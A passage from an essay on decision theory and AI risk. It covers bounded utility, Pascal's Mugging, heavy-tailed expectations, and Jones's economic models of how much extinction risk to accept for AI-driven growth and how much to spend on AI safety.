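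The second procedure fits the idea that a one-in-a-billion chance of making a difference is too small to matter. But it is also the one that can produce cyclic preferences, and its results depend on how many programmes she evaluates together. Fifty million programmes have a combined 5 percent chance of making a difference, which no proposed cutoff would exclude. She would then approve the package but reject each programme in it when considered alone, as happened with the asteroid defence systems.

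The programme stochastically dominates the alternative if it sacrifices nothing. If it is certain to lose one life, neither option dominates, because the programme makes the worst outcome slightly worse. Adding an independent background value, as *Exceeding Expectations* proposes, can change this. If the background value has exponential tails, its average size must reach about a billion lives before the programme dominates.

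### What a ceiling does to the programme

To add a ceiling, let the utility of x lives be 1 − e^(−x/c), with c at 10 billion. Survival then has a utility of almost exactly 1, so the programme adds one billionth to expected utility. Suppose the same money could instead save one person for certain. That would add one ten-billionth to utility if the catastrophe occurs and almost nothing otherwise, because utility would already be so close to its ceiling. Since the catastrophe has a 5 percent chance, the programme is worth as much as saving 200 people for certain.

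| Scale c, in lives | Lives saved for certain that are worth as much as the programme |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 200 |
| 10¹² | 20,000 |
| 10¹⁴ | 2 million |
| 10¹⁶ | 16 million |
| 10¹⁸ | 10 million |

A ceiling can also raise the programme's value relative to saving one person for certain. When c is 10¹⁶, the ceiling reduces the utility of a surviving future to 63 percent of its value without one. It reduces the expected utility of saving one person further, to 40 percent, because that person will probably join a world that already has 10¹⁶ lives.

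Bounded utility therefore resolves Pascal's Mugging in principle, but it cannot settle the case for the programme until we know the upper bound. Beckstead and Thomas also doubt that every good or harm is bounded in value. They are especially sceptical of a lower bound, because each additional year of a bad life does not seem any less bad than the one before.

### When the surviving future may be good or bad

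Bostrom's figures are finite, but someone who is unsure which figure is right may still face an infinite expectation. A participant in the online discussion *punching utilitarians in the face* accepts that the number of future lives is finite, but assigns probabilities to the possible numbers so that the expected number is infinite, like the expected payoff of a St Petersburg game.

If all those lives are good, or if the bad futures have a finite expected total, the expected loss from extinction is infinite. Even the smallest reduction in risk is then worth more than any finite benefit. But extinction also prevents bad futures, and if their expected total is infinite too, the expected loss from extinction is undefined.

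We can test this by replacing the 10¹⁶ good lives in the programme with other futures without extinction. The second row of the table uses a Pasadena game in which each unit of payoff is worth 10¹⁶ good lives. The later rows use Wilkinson's Aquila game, which models life spreading and dying out in isolated clusters. Extinction is worth 0 throughout.

| Surviving future | Standard expected value of the programme | Weak expected value | Principal value |
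|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ good lives | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Pasadena game, in units of 10¹⁶ lives | undefined | 6.9 million | 6.9 million |
| Symmetrical Aquila game | undefined | undefined | 0 |
| Aquila game skewed towards good futures | undefined | undefined | ∞ |
| Aquila game skewed towards bad futures | undefined | undefined | −∞ |

Weak expected value adds an answer only in the second row, where the programme gives an extra one-in-a-billion chance of something worth ln 2 × 10¹⁶ lives. This answer is as fragile as the Pasadena game's value. The Aquila game's tails are too heavy for weak expected value to help.

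Wilkinson argues that a faithful extension of expected value should treat survival and extinction as equally good in the symmetrical case, since every good future has an equally likely bad counterpart. Moving some probability from the bad futures to the good ones is clearly an improvement, so a future with a positive skew must be better than extinction. By the same reasoning, a future with a negative skew must be worse. Whether the programme is good therefore depends on the skew of the future it would preserve.

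Wilkinson also notes that real choices rarely affect survival alone. Measures against deadly pandemics, for example, lower the risk of extinction and leave future people with fewer pandemics. An AI safety programme could affect both the chance of survival and the quality of the future. If it did, even a small effect on the balance between good and bad futures could matter more than the programme's immediate costs.

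AI takeover is harder to assess than extinction. It might leave people alive but without power, or fill the world with other minds whose lives also have value. In that case we cannot set the value of the catastrophe at 0, and both options lead to futures that may be very good or very bad. Even if we are certain that a takeover would be terrible for people alive today, that does not settle which option is better.

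### Christiano's objection from practice

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano came to doubt unbounded utility while trying to answer practical questions about how valuable it is to speed up technological progress and how bad it would be if an unaligned AI took over the world. When he made utility proportional to population, he could not find a sensible way to adjust the calculation to give coherent answers.

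Christiano's remark is a reply to people who regard the St Petersburg game as a special case in which every theory behaves oddly. He says such gambles already dominate ordinary utilitarian reasoning about the future, even without considering exotic possibilities. If so, decision theorists can't dismiss them as curiosities.

One reply, in the discussion *impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, is that unbounded utilities are acceptable as long as extreme outcomes are unlikely enough. This is a stronger condition than Pascal needs to refuse one stranger's offer in Pascal's mugging. The probabilities have to fall fast enough to keep the total expected utility finite, and in the St Petersburg game they don't.

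Beliefs that give a finite expected utility are consistent. If two people each have such beliefs, an even mixture of them also gives a finite expectation, and so do each person's beliefs after updating on any observation to which they gave a positive probability. But we would also need a reason to think the evidence supports such beliefs. Some people in the debate suggest lowering a hypothesis's probability in proportion to the utility at stake. That would make the expectation converge, but it would make beliefs about the world depend on what a person values.

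Another reply is that people can consider only finitely many possible outcomes at a time, so their expectations always exist. Christiano doubts this because he could start listing ways the universe might be and never finish. He gives the example of his parents deciding how to raise him. If he might face infinitely many different decisions in his life, their decision has infinitely many possible outcomes.

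Wilkinson's method gives a different answer, since it can compare many of these futures without requiring a finite expectation. But it does not give the practical guidance Christiano wanted, because a person whose estimate shifts from slightly positive to slightly negative skew must go from accepting any finite sacrifice for survival to preferring extinction.

Christiano's concern about AI does not depend on solving this problem. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano said in September 2026 that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Such a risk to people alive today is reason enough to act, even without assigning a value to the distant future.

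### Growth against extinction in Jones's models

Economic models show how much a ceiling can matter when the probabilities are not tiny. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long society should use an AI technology that raises consumption by 10 percent each year but carries a 1 percent annual chance of human extinction.

Society should stop when the expected loss of life outweighs the extra growth. Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of average consumption, and estimates it at about 6 in the United States today. At that value, a 1 percent chance of losing a year of life is equivalent to losing 6 percent of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain. But life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and the expected loss equals the gain when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption.

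How soon this happens depends on the utility function. Jones uses the same family of functions as Weitzman, with a parameter γ for risk aversion and an added constant that makes being alive better than being dead. Utility is logarithmic and has no upper bound when γ is 1, but when γ is above 1, even infinite consumption gives only finite utility.

| Utility function | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
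|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (no ceiling) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| γ = 2 (ceiling) | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| γ = 3 (ceiling) | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. This value reaches 10 only when c is e⁴, or about 55. When γ is 2, the value is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, society should not use the technology under any of the three functions.

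In a second model, the technology carries a one-time risk of extinction when society adopts it. Jones calculates the highest risk worth accepting, including in the extreme case where consumption immediately becomes infinite.

| Utility function | 10% annual growth | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30% |
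| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

With exactly logarithmic utility, infinite consumption has infinite value, so any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing. When γ is 2, infinite consumption is only slightly better than fast growth, and the acceptable risk is 7.1 percent.

A commenter in *chad jones paper modeling ai and x risk vs growth* objects that the caution follows directly from the assumption, because people who care little about enormously good futures will not risk much to reach them. This is a fair objection for consumption, but the last column shows that the ceiling does not apply to everything of value in the model. Longer lives add years of utility rather than more consumption within each year, and the total number of those years has no ceiling.

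This matters most when the future counts for nearly as much as the present. Jones divides each year's utility by a rate that combines impatience, births and deaths. In one of his examples, the rate is 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent if AI halves the death rate. Total welfare is then about 11 times as high with AI, so with γ at 2 or 3 society should accept a risk of up to 91 percent. If the rate with AI fell to zero, welfare would be infinite and any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable. If AI does not reduce the death rate, caring more about the future lowers the acceptable risk, because there is more to lose. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, it falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent.

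Christiano's problem arises again in the model because bounding each person's utility does not bound the welfare of a growing population over unlimited time.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that society will develop advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. The argument depends only on a sizeable risk to people already alive. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per capita.

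The main case assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. With γ at 2 and no weight on future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for the decade. The best share falls to 8.3 percent if the initial risk is 0.5 percent, and to zero if it is 0.1 percent.

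Jones also runs 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including initial risks between 0 and 2 percent. On average, the justified spending is 8.1 percent of GDP. Spending at least 1 percent is justified in about 65 percent of the simulations, but no spending is justified in a third of them, usually because the risk is small or difficult to reduce.

The ceiling on utility makes little difference in Jones's model. Substituting logarithmic utility into his equation, while keeping the value of a life the same, raises the share from 15.8 to 18.0 percent. With γ at 3, the share is 14.2 percent. The main benefit in this model is keeping people alive, and Jones takes the value of a life from existing estimates. The choice of utility function mattered far more in the earlier models because they involved enormous increases in consumption.

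The number of future lives matters much more. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the share of GDP from 15.8 to 29.5 percent. If we instead count Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives and value each as Jones values a future person, the same equation gives about 99 percent. The stakes are still finite, so weak expected value would not lower that figure.
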